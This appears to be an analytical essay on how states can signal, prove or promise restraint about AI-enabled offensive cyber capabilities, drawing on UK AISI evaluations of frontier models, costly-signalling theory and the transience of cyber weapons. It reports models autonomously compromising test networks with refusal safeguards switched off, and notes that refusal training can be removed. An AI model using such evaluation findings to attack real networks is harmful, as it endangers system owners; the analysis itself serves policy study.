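# How states should signal and interpret frontier AI offensive cyber capabilities

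## What AI can now do in cyber operations, and why a state might want others to know

Offensive cyber capability is the means to enter, spy on, disrupt or damage another party's computer systems. It has long depended on scarce specialists, who may need days or weeks to work through a single network. During 2026, general-purpose AI models began to do much of that work unaided, at least in test networks. Governments with such models must now decide how much of this capability to show, and judge what other governments show them. Signalling theory, which economists and political scientists use to explain when one party should believe another's claims about itself, covers much of this problem. But cyber capabilities fit the theory awkwardly, because proving that a capability exists tends to make it less effective.

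Suppose state A's intelligence service has an AI system that can break into the networks running a rival's ports. The rival, B, is considering a blockade of one of A's allies. The threat of paralysed ports might deter B, but only if B's planners know that A can carry it out. If A simply tells them, they have good reason to doubt it, because a state without the ability could make the same claim. If A proves it by naming the flaw in the port software, B's engineers will repair the flaw within the week, search for others like it, and perhaps study the method for use against A. Unlike a tank, which A could show to B and still use afterwards, this way into the ports is lost once A reveals the flaw.

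A state gains no deterrence from a cyber capability if its rival knows too little about it, and may lose the advantage if the rival learns too much. Most practical questions about signalling in this field concern how much to reveal between those limits, and how far AI has widened the range.

### The vocabulary

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, and an exploit is a working method of using it. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to those who could fix it. Exploits for zero-days are so valuable because no repair exists yet. Access means a foothold inside the target's systems. The payload is whatever the intruder runs after getting in, such as a program that copies files or one that stops a machine.

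The same access to a system can serve espionage or an attack, depending on the payload. Espionage takes information while leaving the system running, and works best when the owner never notices, whereas an attack disrupts or damages the system, which the owner usually notices soon. A defender who finds an intruder reading files may therefore struggle to tell a spy from an attacker who has not yet delivered the payload. For the same reason, if a state demonstrates its espionage capability by revealing that it has been inside a rival's network, the rival may interpret the intrusion as preparation for war.

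A signal is an act or statement meant to change what a receiver believes. Deterrence is the use of a threat to persuade another party not to do something. Coercion is the wider term, which also covers threats that push a party to do something or to undo what it has done. In the port case, A is deterring B before the blockade starts. If A waits until the ships are in place and then demands their withdrawal, it needs a harder kind of coercion, because B would have to back down in public. Deterrence is easier for B to accept because it can stay at home and say that it never planned a blockade.

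### What the British tests found

The best public evidence on what AI can do in cyber operations comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation in the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. AISI tests frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Some tests are short "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model must exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden token. Others take place in cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must turn an initial foothold into control of the whole network.

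In April 2026 AISI published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, on a model from the American company Anthropic. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The more telling test was The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. The network was small, weakly defended and unmonitored, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms, so AISI said it could not be sure that the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

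A newer version of Mythos Preview soon overcame some of those limits. It completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that the earlier version had failed to complete, in three of ten attempts and raised its score on The Last Ones to six of ten, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also finished The Last Ones, and AISI concluded that the gains were not confined to one family of models, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. For anyone judging a rival state, that may matter more than any single score. Two companies reached the same level in the same month, so a government with strong AI developers of its own had little reason to treat the capability as one firm's secret.

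AISI also tracks the length of tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In February 2026, it estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. The previous November, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

A much harder test followed on 1 December 2026. AISI had spent five months building a range called Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy contained no weak path for the model to find, and it followed much of the standard advice on defending a company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models compromised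 the network in every completed run, without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) explains that an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run.

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in computing, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

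### How far the result carries

Three conditions made the test easier for the models. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make a public model refuse this kind of work, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sensibly concludes that the result shows a large jump in ability but does not show that a member of the public could use the released model to break into a real company.

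For a state, the safeguards hardly matter, because a government with its own model, or a special arrangement with the developer, would not be using the public version. The setup error matters more, because getting in at the edge of a network is often a large part of an operation, and Zero Energy provides less evidence about that stage than AISI intended. The lack of defenders probably matters most. A spy has to stay unnoticed, sometimes for years, and a range without defenders cannot show whether a model is stealthy. Such a range provides better evidence about a fast, noisy break-in, but even then the test ends at control of the network and does not cover the payload.

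A separate evaluation makes it harder to attribute the jump to one badly configured range. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security firm Irregular reports that it worked with OpenAI to test the model on 226 challenges on real systems. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Well over half remained unsolved, so a perfect score on a single simulated network could exaggerate what the model can do.

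OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the level above the "High" it gave GPT-5.6 Sol. Under OpenAI's published definition, a model is Critical if it can find and build working zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. AISI said its results support the rating for both Astra models. Zero Energy is mainly relevant to the second criterion because it is a single simulated company network. Irregular's tests on real systems come closer to the first.

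All these tests measure production capacity, the ability to make new exploits. A government also holds an exploit stock, the exploits it already has, and may have access to foreign networks that its people obtained years ago. The AISI ranges provide no evidence about either. The tests also don't show what an experienced intelligence service could do with the same model, its own tools, and staff to steer the model, which is presumably more than the model achieves alone.

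### Months, and then everyone

On 22 June 2026 the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) jointly warned that they expected frontier models to exceed industry's forecasts and transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote. Reuters' *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns* (2026) reported that the three-page statement gave few details and mostly repeated core advice, such as patching quickly and keeping systems offline unless they need to be online. The signatories included the head of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency, but the text cited no secret sources, according to CyberScoop's *Intel agencies*.

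The statement was weak evidence, but later results have supported it. In April the best model could sometimes take over a weakly defended network, and by the end of the year two models were reliably taking over a hardened one.

The agencies also worried about how soon such abilities would spread beyond the companies that built them. The usual measure is how far open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, modify and run, lag behind closed ones. Once a developer has released the weights, it can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and users can strip out many of the safeguards. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, estimates that the best open-weight model on cyber tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier.

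Other measurements are similar. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The lag was four months on short tasks and seven on cyber ranges, where a model has to sustain a long operation. Open-weight models also seem to trail further in cyber than in general ability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, only 93 days behind on general benchmarks at the start of December.

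A single benchmark can make a model look stronger than it is. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known vulnerabilities, beating two leading American models. Those two stayed ahead on a test of developing exploits for real vulnerabilities. Epoch AI's index is a better guide to how the models compare overall.

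If a lag of six to seven months held, an open-weight model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra would arrive around May or June 2027. This date is a calculation from the lag more than a forecast, and AISI warned in July that its own estimate of the lag could not predict whether open-weight models would match the spring's big jumps. Still, a state that wants credit for a capability others lack should probably expect its lead to last months.

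### Who is listening

In the port case A had one listener. A public signal has many, and they want different things from it.

Disclosing an AI cyber capability is meant to deter rivals, but it also shows them that the capability is achievable, which helps them decide where to invest. Allies may feel safer, or may wonder whose networks the disclosing state is practising on. Defenders get a warning. When AISI published the Zero Energy results, the NCSC addressed its own post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), to all organisations. Defenders in a rival state can also read it and repair their networks, closing routes that Britain or its allies could have used to get in.

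Criminals learn what is now worth trying and roughly what it costs. They don't need to wait for the best models. Axios reported that researchers at the security company Dream found in August that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. The public learns that its hospitals and banks may be easier to break into than it thought, and can press its government to act.

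A sender has little control over which of these audiences thinks a message is meant for it. The Five Eyes agencies advised organisations on patching and old equipment. Andrew Garbarino, chair of the US House Homeland Security Committee, responded that China was "just months, if not now weeks, away" from matching American frontier AI, CyberScoop reported.

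## How costly signals work, for capability and for intention

A's bare claim that it can paralyse B's ports is what economists call cheap talk, because A could make it just as easily if it were false. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence showed how a party in A's position could make its claim credible. In his model, employers cannot see how able job applicants are, and education does not make anyone more productive. But a degree takes more effort for less able people, so if it is hard enough, only able people will get one, and employers can identify them by it. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, by the political scientist James Fearon (1997), adapted the idea to states that want to convince each other they would fight over an issue. In both settings, a signal is credible if a party without the claimed quality would find it too costly to send.

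To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a state gains 10 if its rival comes to believe that it has strong cyber capabilities. It can try to convince the rival with a display, such as breaking into a copy of a well-defended network while foreign observers watch. A strong state already has the people and tools, so the display costs it 4. A weak state would have to hire and buy them, at a cost of 12. The strong state would end up 6 ahead and the weak state 2 behind, so only strong states stage the display, and the rival can treat it as good evidence of strength.

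Suppose that AI models take over much of the specialists' work, and the weak state's cost falls to 8. As long as the rival believes what it sees, a weak state makes a net gain of 2 by staging the display, so both kinds of state stage it and the rival learns nothing from it. The rival would presumably notice and start to discount displays, which makes bluffing less attractive. If half of all states were strong, and the benefit of a display shrank in proportion to the rival's doubts, a quarter of the weak states would end up bluffing. The rival should then think it 80% likely that a state staging the display is strong.

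The strong state could also stage a larger display. If costs rise in proportion to size, the display must be slightly more than a quarter larger to deter the weak state from imitating it, which costs the strong state a little over 5. Before AI, a display somewhat smaller than the original would have been enough, at a cost of about 3.3. In this example, AI raises the strong state's cost of sending a credible signal by half, even though it lowers the cost of a given display only for the weak state.

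How well a display distinguishes strong states from weak ones depends on the ratio between their costs. If AI cut the cost of displays to a tenth for everyone, strong states could stand out as well as before by staging ten times as much. But no display of any size would distinguish them if AI made the cost the same for strong and weak states.

Computing costs won't distinguish capable states from others, since any government can afford what AISI's test runs cost. For now, states differ in whether they have access to the kind of model AISI tested, but that difference will probably disappear once open-weight models catch up. A display that also requires experienced operators, or network access that took years to build, should distinguish states for longer.

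### Four ways to pay for a signal

Fearon distinguished two kinds of costly signal, which he called tying hands and sinking costs. Kai Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that they differ both in when the state bears the cost, now or later, and in whether the cost depends on what the state does next. Combining these two differences gives four possibilities, so Quek added installment costs and reducible costs.

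This work is mostly about resolve, the willingness to carry out a threat. Cyber threats also raise the question of capability, since B may doubt both that A can shut B's ports and that A would do it.

A **tying-hands** signal penalizes the state later, and only if it backs down. The idea goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling in the 1950s, as Reiter (2025) recounts in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book about how the United States makes its threats credible. In the port case, A's president could announce on television that A will shut B's ports if a blockade begins. If the blockade begins and the ports keep working, voters and allies will see the president fail. A state that cannot shut the ports is certain to fail if B starts the blockade anyway, so the announcement is some evidence of capability as well as of resolve. But the penalty is probably smaller than for a promise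 to send troops, because the president can say that the attack went ahead and B is hiding the damage, and the public has no easy way to check.

A **sunk-cost** signal requires a state to give up something now that it cannot recover, whatever it does next. State A could report a valuable zero-day to the software's maker and announce that it had been keeping it for operations. A state with hundreds of others loses little by doing this, while a state with only one loses its whole stockpile, so the disclosure can separate strong states from weak ones. Pure examples are rare. Mobilising troops is the textbook one, but Fearon and Quek both point out that leaders who mobilise in public also stake their reputations on what follows.

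**Installment costs** are future payments that the state commits to making whatever happens. Quek's example is an American nuclear base in an allied country. Building it is a sunk cost, while guarding and running it is an installment cost, which he puts at roughly $260 million a year for a NATO base. The cyber equivalent might be a permanent command with several thousand staff, or a ten-year lease on a dedicated data centre. B has to guess whether A will go on paying. A lease with no exit is fairly convincing, but an annual budget is less so if the next parliament can cut it. Quek observes that a state in this position may also need to tie its hands, for instance by passing a law that makes the cut harder.

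**Reducible costs.** The state bears a cost now but recovers some of it if it carries out its threat. Bomb shelters are the clearest case, because they are a waste of money in peacetime but worth the expense in war. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans evacuated families from the Guantanamo base, and Soviet military intelligence reported that American hospitals had orders to prepare for casualties. Quek notes that Khrushchev received this report shortly before he wrote to propose a settlement.

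A could do something similar by taking the controls of its own power grid offline, stocking spare parts and moving its hospitals to paper records. These steps are expensive and inconvenient, and they help mainly if B retaliates, so B may infer that A expects retaliation. But the Five Eyes agencies now recommend some of the same precautions to everyone because of AI, so B would have to look for something more specific, such as hospitals switching to paper in the week before a deadline.

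In Fearon's formal model, leaders who signal by tying their hands or sinking costs never bluff, meaning that they always respond if a rival challenges them. They do better on average by tying their hands, even though this carries a greater risk of war. A leader who has tied their hands loses nothing if the rival gives way, whereas sunk costs are lost in any case. But if the rival does not give way, the leader will find it hard to back down. For cyber threats, the no-bluffing result depends on the audience being able to tell whether the leader followed through, which is doubtful when the attack is secret.

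### What experiments have found

Quek also tested the four kinds of cost on people. In December 2017 he recruited 1,707 American adults on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. All of them read that country X was threatening war unless country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. He randomly assigned each person one kind of cost, and a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant extremely costly. Then he asked how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The average answers were:

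| Kind of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 | Change from 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 | +0.85 |
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 | +0.46 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 | +0.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 | +1.84 |

Reducible costs did best, and they were the only kind that helped when the cost was low. For the other three, low-cost signals scored slightly lower on average than costless ones, though the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Fearon had suggested this might happen because a half-hearted signal may show that the sender isn't willing to bear the cost of a proper one. The gain from installment costs between 0 and 10 could also be due to chance.

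The size of the advantage for reducible costs is uncertain. The four threats that cost nothing should have been equally credible, but their scores ran from 3.11 to 4.45, so the wording of each description seems to have affected people's answers. Reducible costs started from the lowest score, and at a cost of 10 they scored about the same as tying hands (4.95 against 4.91). The experiment best supports the conclusion that costly signals persuade and cheap ones mostly don't, which is a problem for states hoping to impress rivals with displays that AI has made cheap.

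People also seem to give some weight to threats that cost nothing to make. Of the people who read about a sunk-cost signal with a cost of 0, 54% thought the threat credible. In theory, such cheap talk should convey nothing, at least when the sender has every reason to bluff.

An earlier study gave the theory less support. In *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, Quek (2016) had people play signalling games for money, online and in a laboratory. As the theory predicts, senders were more likely to sink costs when he had assigned them high resolve. Contrary to the theory, receivers were equally likely to give way whether or not the sender had paid. Officials planning an expensive demonstration may therefore find it much more convincing than the rival's officials do.

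Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) found in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* that members of the Israeli Knesset and the public both judged a state more resolved when it had tied its hands or sunk costs. However, Knesset members varied a lot in how much they believed the signals. Their general outlook on foreign policy explained this variation, but their military or political experience did not. A can therefore send the same signal to two successive governments in B and get different results.

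Two later papers by Joshua Kertzer, who co-wrote the Knesset study, help show how well such experiments apply to governments. *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022) compared 162 pairs of experimental treatments on political elites and ordinary people, and found that political scientists exaggerate the difference between the two groups. Quek's sample of American adults is therefore less of a problem than it looks, but the stripped-down scenario is a bigger one. *Abstraction and Detail in Experimental Design* (2023), which Kertzer wrote with four colleagues, found that adding context to a scenario weakens the effect of whatever the experimenter is testing. Real crises have plenty of context, so the effects in Quek's table are probably larger than they would be in a real crisis.

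Governments also decide in groups. In *Diplomacy by Committee* (2025), Carly Wayne, Kertzer and two colleagues found that groups start with a higher estimate of an adversary's resolve than individuals do, and revise it less when a signal arrives. If this holds for cyber capability, a display by A will do little to move a committee in B that settled its view of A years ago. A display would do more for a state that B has no firm opinion about yet.

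### Proof, and what silence means

A costly signal is credible because a state would lose too much by sending it falsely. Verifiable evidence rules out lying altogether, because B can inspect the thing itself or trusts someone who has. In a presentation on persuasion experiments, Frechette (2017) explains that, at the theoretical extremes, cheap talk transmits no information, while disclosure, where a sender may keep quiet but may not lie, transmits all of it through a process that economists call unravelling.

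His experiment used an urn with two blue balls and one red one. The receiver wins $2 for guessing the colour of the drawn ball correctly, and the sender wins $2 if the receiver guesses red. When messages are verifiable, the sender must either tell the truth or send nothing. A sender who decides after seeing the ball will report a red one and keep quiet about a blue one. A receiver who gets no message should therefore guess blue, so staying silent doesn't help the sender.

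The same thing happens with many levels of capability. Suppose capability runs from 0 to 10, B considers every level equally likely, and each state wants B's estimate of it to be as high as possible. If no state proves its level, B's best guess for each is 5, so states above 5 gain by proving theirs. B then knows that the silent states are between 0 and 5 and lowers its guess for them to 2.5, so those above 2.5 prove their level too. This continues until only a state at 0 has no reason to do so. If states could prove their level without giving anything up, B could reasonably infer that a silent state was weak.

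Proving a cyber capability has a cost, and that cost quickly weakens the inference from silence. Suppose proof costs 2. A state at level 4 that proves its level is left with 2. If it stays silent, B places it among the states between 0 and 4 and guesses 2, so it does equally well either way. Every state below 4 is better off silent. If proof costs 4, the dividing line moves up to 8, and B knows only that a silent state is between 0 and 8. At a cost of 5 or more, nobody proves anything, and B is back to guessing 5 for everyone.

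Robert Verrecchia, an accounting theorist, established the general result in 1983. He considered company managers who hold information that would help their competitors if published. Investors can't tell whether a silent manager is hiding bad news or protecting a good position, so they cannot assume the worst. Similarly, A would lose its access to the ports by proving it, so one would expect silence both from a state with an excellent way in and from a state with none. If the strongest states also have the most to lose from proof, even they may say nothing.

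If a government finds an easier way to prove its capability, less capable states will also find it worthwhile to prove theirs, and any state's silence will look worse. That includes the government's own silence the next time it has nothing to show, which may be one reason for a state with an uneven record to be careful about setting up regular demonstrations.

Other sources of information can change how much a state chooses to reveal. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) analyses cases in which several senders inform one receiver. When concealment is costly, under some conditions each sender reveals more if the others do. When disclosure is costly, the effect can reverse, and each sender reveals less because it expects others to reveal more. The receiver may even end up worse off with an additional sender or better outside information.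 If an AI company or a public evaluator has already given B a fair idea of what A's models can do, A has less reason to send a costly signal of its own. B then learns more about the models but may learn less about what A's intelligence service can do with them.

Even if A could prove its strength without giving anything up, B would still have to be ready to believe something unwelcome. To infer weakness from silence, B would also have to be confident that A could have proved any strength it had. Officials who would like A to be weak can easily read its silence as weakness, and officials who want a bigger budget can just as easily read it as a sign of a hidden arsenal.

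### Why a promise is harder to believe than a threat

To deter B from a blockade, A must convince B that it can shut B's ports and that it will leave them alone if there is no blockade. Otherwise, B gains nothing by holding back. The second becomes harder as A's capability grows, and no demonstration on a test network can settle it, because it depends on what A will choose to do.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider an extreme case in which the United States is about to get AI that outperforms people at most or all cognitive tasks, well before anyone else. Other states fear that this will give it a "decisive strategic advantage", the ability to dominate them indefinitely in every form of power, partly through devastating cyber-attacks. Some of them might start a war to prevent it. Patell and Guest ask whether the United States could credibly commit itself to restraint,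 which they define as not threatening other countries' survival even once it had the power to. They don't claim that such an advantage is technically possible, because their argument only requires that rivals might think so.

Lisa Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with separating signalling from commitment, which scholars had often confused. A signal shows B what kind of state A is, while a commitment changes what A will want to do later. Patell and Guest find that signalling in this sense achieves little.

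They show this with a short game. A is either restrained, and would gain nothing from exploiting its advantage, or aggressive, and would gain a great deal. B does not know which type A is. A sends a signal, and B decides whether to start a preventive conflict that would hurt both sides. If B holds back, A obtains its advantage and chooses whether to use it.

Suppose the conflict would cost each side 5, an aggressive A would gain 10 from exploiting its advantage, and A tries to prove its good intentions with a sunk cost. A restrained A will pay up to 5, since beyond that it would be better off fighting. An aggressive A will pay up to 15, because it avoids a loss of 5 and gains 10 later. The aggressive state will therefore pay any price the restrained state would, and B learns nothing. The display of capability worked because it was more expensive for the state that the rival wanted to screen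 out, whereas here both kinds of state pay the same and the aggressive one has more to gain. Installment costs fail in the same way, since A pays them whether or not it attacks.

Costs that A incurs only if it attacks can make its promise credible. If breaking the promise costs A 10 or more, even an aggressive A will keep it, so B can rely on the promise without knowing which kind of state A is. Tying hands can work this way, and so can reducible costs if A recovers them through good behaviour. Patell and Guest think reducible costs are among the more promising options because they don't depend on voters or foreign governments punishing anyone. They also find that such costs reveal A's type in a special case, when an aggressive A is so afraid of leaving its advantage unused, and perhaps seeing a rival catch up, that it would rather fight at once than accept the penalty.

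### Testing a promise to spare civilian infrastructure

A could make a more modest promise never to use its cyber capabilities to attack B's hospitals, water or electricity supply. The promise cannot cover B's ports, because A wants B to keep worrying about attacks on them.

The first difficulty Patell and Guest raise is the power-shift problem. A's promise has to hold even after A becomes much stronger, and A's behaviour today may be little guide to what it would do then. For now, A has good reason not to black out B's cities, since B might do the same to A. Suppose A then develops models that can disable a power grid within hours and keep B's operators out of A's own grid. The gain from an attack might rise from 10 to 40. A penalty of 12 would have kept even an aggressive government to its word before the change, but not afterwards.

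The penalty may shrink as well. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country benefited. Foreign governments punish each other through later dealings, which matter less to a state that has outgrown the others. Patell and Guest expect some damage to reputation to remain but don't think it would be enough. Secrecy adds a problem specific to cyber operations, because if B loses power and nobody can show who caused it, A's reputation may not suffer at all.

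Their second difficulty is the type-shift problem, in which a restrained government becomes an aggressive one. Elections and reshuffles replace the people who made the promise, and those who remain may change their minds once an attack looks easy. Patell and Guest argue that B should hold back only while the probability of such a change is no greater than B's loss from a preventive conflict divided by its loss if A exploits its advantage. If B would lose 5 in the first case and 50 in the second, it can tolerate a 10% chance. Few governments could persuade a rival that the chance of a change over several elections was that low.

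But losing some electricity for a few days is much less serious than losing independence. If B's loss from an attack on infrastructure would be 10, B can tolerate a 50% chance under the same formula. B can accept a narrow promise more easily because it can survive being wrong about it.

Some of the remedies are political. A can renew the promise regularly, so that B hears it from each new government, and appoint people with a record of caution. It can also write the promise into law, but to reassure B the law would have to name cyber-attacks on infrastructure explicitly. Patell and Guest's reading of American law shows how easily it could otherwise fail to cover them. A president must normally notify the congressional intelligence committees of a covert action before it begins. But in extraordinary circumstances the president can tell only a small group of leaders, or explain the lack of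 notice afterwards "in a timely fashion", with no fixed deadline. A 2014 bill on war powers, which Congress never passed, defined significant armed conflict as a combat operation involving members of the armed forces and lasting more than a week. An attack in which AI agents shut down a power grid overnight would meet neither condition.

A could go further and make the attack impossible, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. A could either build only AI systems that lack the dangerous capability, or build systems that have it but refuse to use it, even when their operators ask. If B were sure such a guarantee was in place, neither a shift in power nor a change of government would matter.

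It is hard to be sure that a model is harmless. Developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and a government that held the weights of its own models could easily undo their training to refuse. B would have to verify that the models it knows about are harmless and that A has no others. Each new model would need the same guarantee, including those that AI systems help to build.

Removing the capability altogether is difficult for a different reason. Attacking a power grid and repairing it both start with finding its weak points. A model that could not find them would be little use for defending A's own grid, so A would have a strong reason to keep a capable model somewhere.

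Patell and Guest discuss more speculative mechanisms, which they say lie far outside what governments would accept today. One is escrow, in which A would keep a large number of AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, on the understanding that the host will seize or destroy them if A breaks its promise. This is a reducible cost, and it could be large. After an attack on infrastructure, however, the host would need to be confident, perhaps within hours, that A was responsible, and A would be tempted to make the attack look like someone else's.

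Another is a weapon with built-in limits, such as a missile that disables itself over certain territory. The paper points out that a weapon can determine its location much more easily than whether its owner is acting in self-defence. A cyber equivalent would be a payload that checks which system it has reached and stops if it finds a hospital. That could reduce accidents, but it would do less to reassure B. B would have to inspect the payload to believe in the limit, and would then know how to block the payload. A could also write another payload without the limit.

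A third is automatic punishment, such as a switch that cuts the power to A's military data centres if A strikes first. Patell and Guest note in a footnote that something like this may already exist without the automation, citing Volt Typhoon, the group that American agencies accuse of getting into US critical infrastructure on behalf of China. If B has a foothold in A's power grid, A has a good reason to leave B's grid alone. B's ability to retaliate probably does more to make A's promise believable than anything A could say, at least until A's models can find and remove the foothold.

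Making the promise can also hint at new capabilities. Patell and Guest warn that new rules for secret weapons programmes could suggest to rivals that new AI weapons are coming. If A suddenly promises not to attack power grids, B may wonder what new capability A has. A promise that several states make together, before any of them has an obvious lead, would reveal less.

Patell and Guest's conclusion depends on what rivals believe. If a rival is certain that the United States will get a decisive advantage and that it wants to use it, credible restraint is very difficult, though they think it might be possible with a great deal of policy effort and some technical breakthroughs. They regard that case as unrealistic, because a real rival is probably unsure whether such an advantage can exist, whether the United States is on course to get it, and whether the United States would use it against them.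 The rival may also expect to catch up. Restraint measures can then be temporary and leave some doubt, as long as they keep the rival's fear below the point at which it would start a war. Several weak measures together might be enough to do that.

The promise about infrastructure can benefit from the same uncertainty, but more for some targets than others. If A attacked hospitals, it would gain little military advantage and provoke a great deal of anger, so a modest penalty should be enough to deter it, and B can reasonably believe the promise most of the time. The electricity grid, however, also supplies factories, radar stations and naval bases. In a war over the blockade, A's gain from cutting it could exceed any penalty A had agreed to in peacetime, so B would be wise to keep its generators fuelled.

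## Why showing a cyber capability uses it up, and what AI changes

How much B can infer from A's silence depends on what A would lose by proving its capability. Proving a capability can use up most of it, and AI changes some parts of that loss far more than others.

### From flaw to patch

In *A Matter of Time* (2018), the political scientist Max Smeets examines the transitoriness of cyber weapons, which can do harm only for a limited time. All weapons age, but he argues that cyber weapons differ from others in kind as well as degree. A missile loses value as rivals spend years and money on better defences, whereas a cyber weapon usually depends on a software flaw that the software's maker can fix at any time, sometimes without knowing that the flaw mattered.

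Such a weapon becomes possible when a programmer makes the mistake and users install the flawed software. A's researchers find the flaw, write an exploit, and fit it to a target and a payload. Later, the software's maker learns of the flaw and releases a patch, which users install over days or years. The weapon keeps its full value until the patch comes out and then works against fewer and fewer machines. If A uses the weapon or shows it to B, the maker learns of the flaw sooner and users get the patch sooner.

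Some flaws don't follow this course. In the RAND study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) call a flaw "immortal" if it is in a product that its maker no longer updates. Other flaws disappear from new versions because programmers happened to rewrite that part of the code, but attackers can still use them against anyone running the old version.

Smeets offers six propositions on why some cyber weapons last longer than others, covering the type of vulnerability, the access, the payload, the attacker, and the defender. A flaw in a chip, for instance, should outlast one in a web browser, because the maker can't quickly replace everyone's chips. Access through a stolen password ends when the owner changes the password, while access through a forgotten router may last for years. A payload that copies files can go unnoticed, but port staff will notice at once if a payload stops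 their cranes. A careful attacker leaves fewer traces, and a good security team finds them sooner.

Smeets concludes that transitoriness benefits great powers, presumably because they can afford to keep replacing what they lose. Even a small arsenal can be expensive. Tierney, Wilson and colleagues estimated in *Quantifying Vulnerability Lifespans for U.S. Marine Corps Joint Cyber Weapons* that the Marines would need to spend roughly $125 million to $375 million over five years to have at least five working weapons at all times. In another article, *The Strategic Promise of Offensive Cyber Operations* (2018), Smeets points out that a state wanting to hit an enemy's forces wherever they mobilise has to maintain a separate capability for each likely place.

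### Four ways to lose it

Suppose A proves its claim by stopping one crane in B's main port for ten minutes, and tells B it was responsible. B's engineers can now damage A's capability in four ways.

They can find the flaw and report it to the crane software's maker, who will patch it. The patch protects every port that installs it, including ports in countries that worry A more than B does. If the operation relied on several flaws, A may lose them all. Stuxnet, for example, the worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear plant, used four zero-days in Microsoft software.

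Because an exploit is code, whoever captures it can copy it and use it against anyone who hasn't patched, including the state that revealed it. Rovner (2017), in *Are Cyber Weapons Too Dangerous to Use?*, recounts reports that WannaCry and NotPetya, two attacks that spread around the world that year, used tools possibly stolen from the US National Security Agency.

They can also learn to recognise A's operators by their code, servers and working habits, and then look for the same signs elsewhere. A ten-minute demonstration at a port could expose a spying operation in B's foreign ministry that relied on the same tools.

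Finally, defenders can close off the attacker's access, which may be the hardest thing to replace. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to more than 230,000 people in Ukraine for several hours, after spending months studying the networks and stealing operators' passwords. An attacker who had to repeat that work after a demonstration would face a more watchful victim.

AI helps A recover from some of these losses more than others. A model that finds flaws can find a replacement for the one in the crane software. The UK AI Security Institute saw OpenAI's Astra models build their own tools, so A might also be able to use new code for each operation, which would mean that exposing one revealed less about the others. But a model that is good at breaking in does not restore the three years A spent undetected inside B's port authority.

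### Why one use may not be the last

A cyber weapon can remain usable after its first attack, though many writers assume it works only once. Hall (2017), in *Time Sensitivity in Cyberweapon Reusability*, a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, describes what must happen before it stops working. The victim must notice the attack, work out which flaw the attacker used, and analyse the weapon to find signatures that security software can recognise. Someone, usually the software's maker, must then write a patch, test that it doesn't break anything else, and get it to users, who must install it. Until they do, the attacker can use the weapon against other targets, or even the same one. Attackers can prolong this period by encrypting the code, varying it, or erasing their traces.

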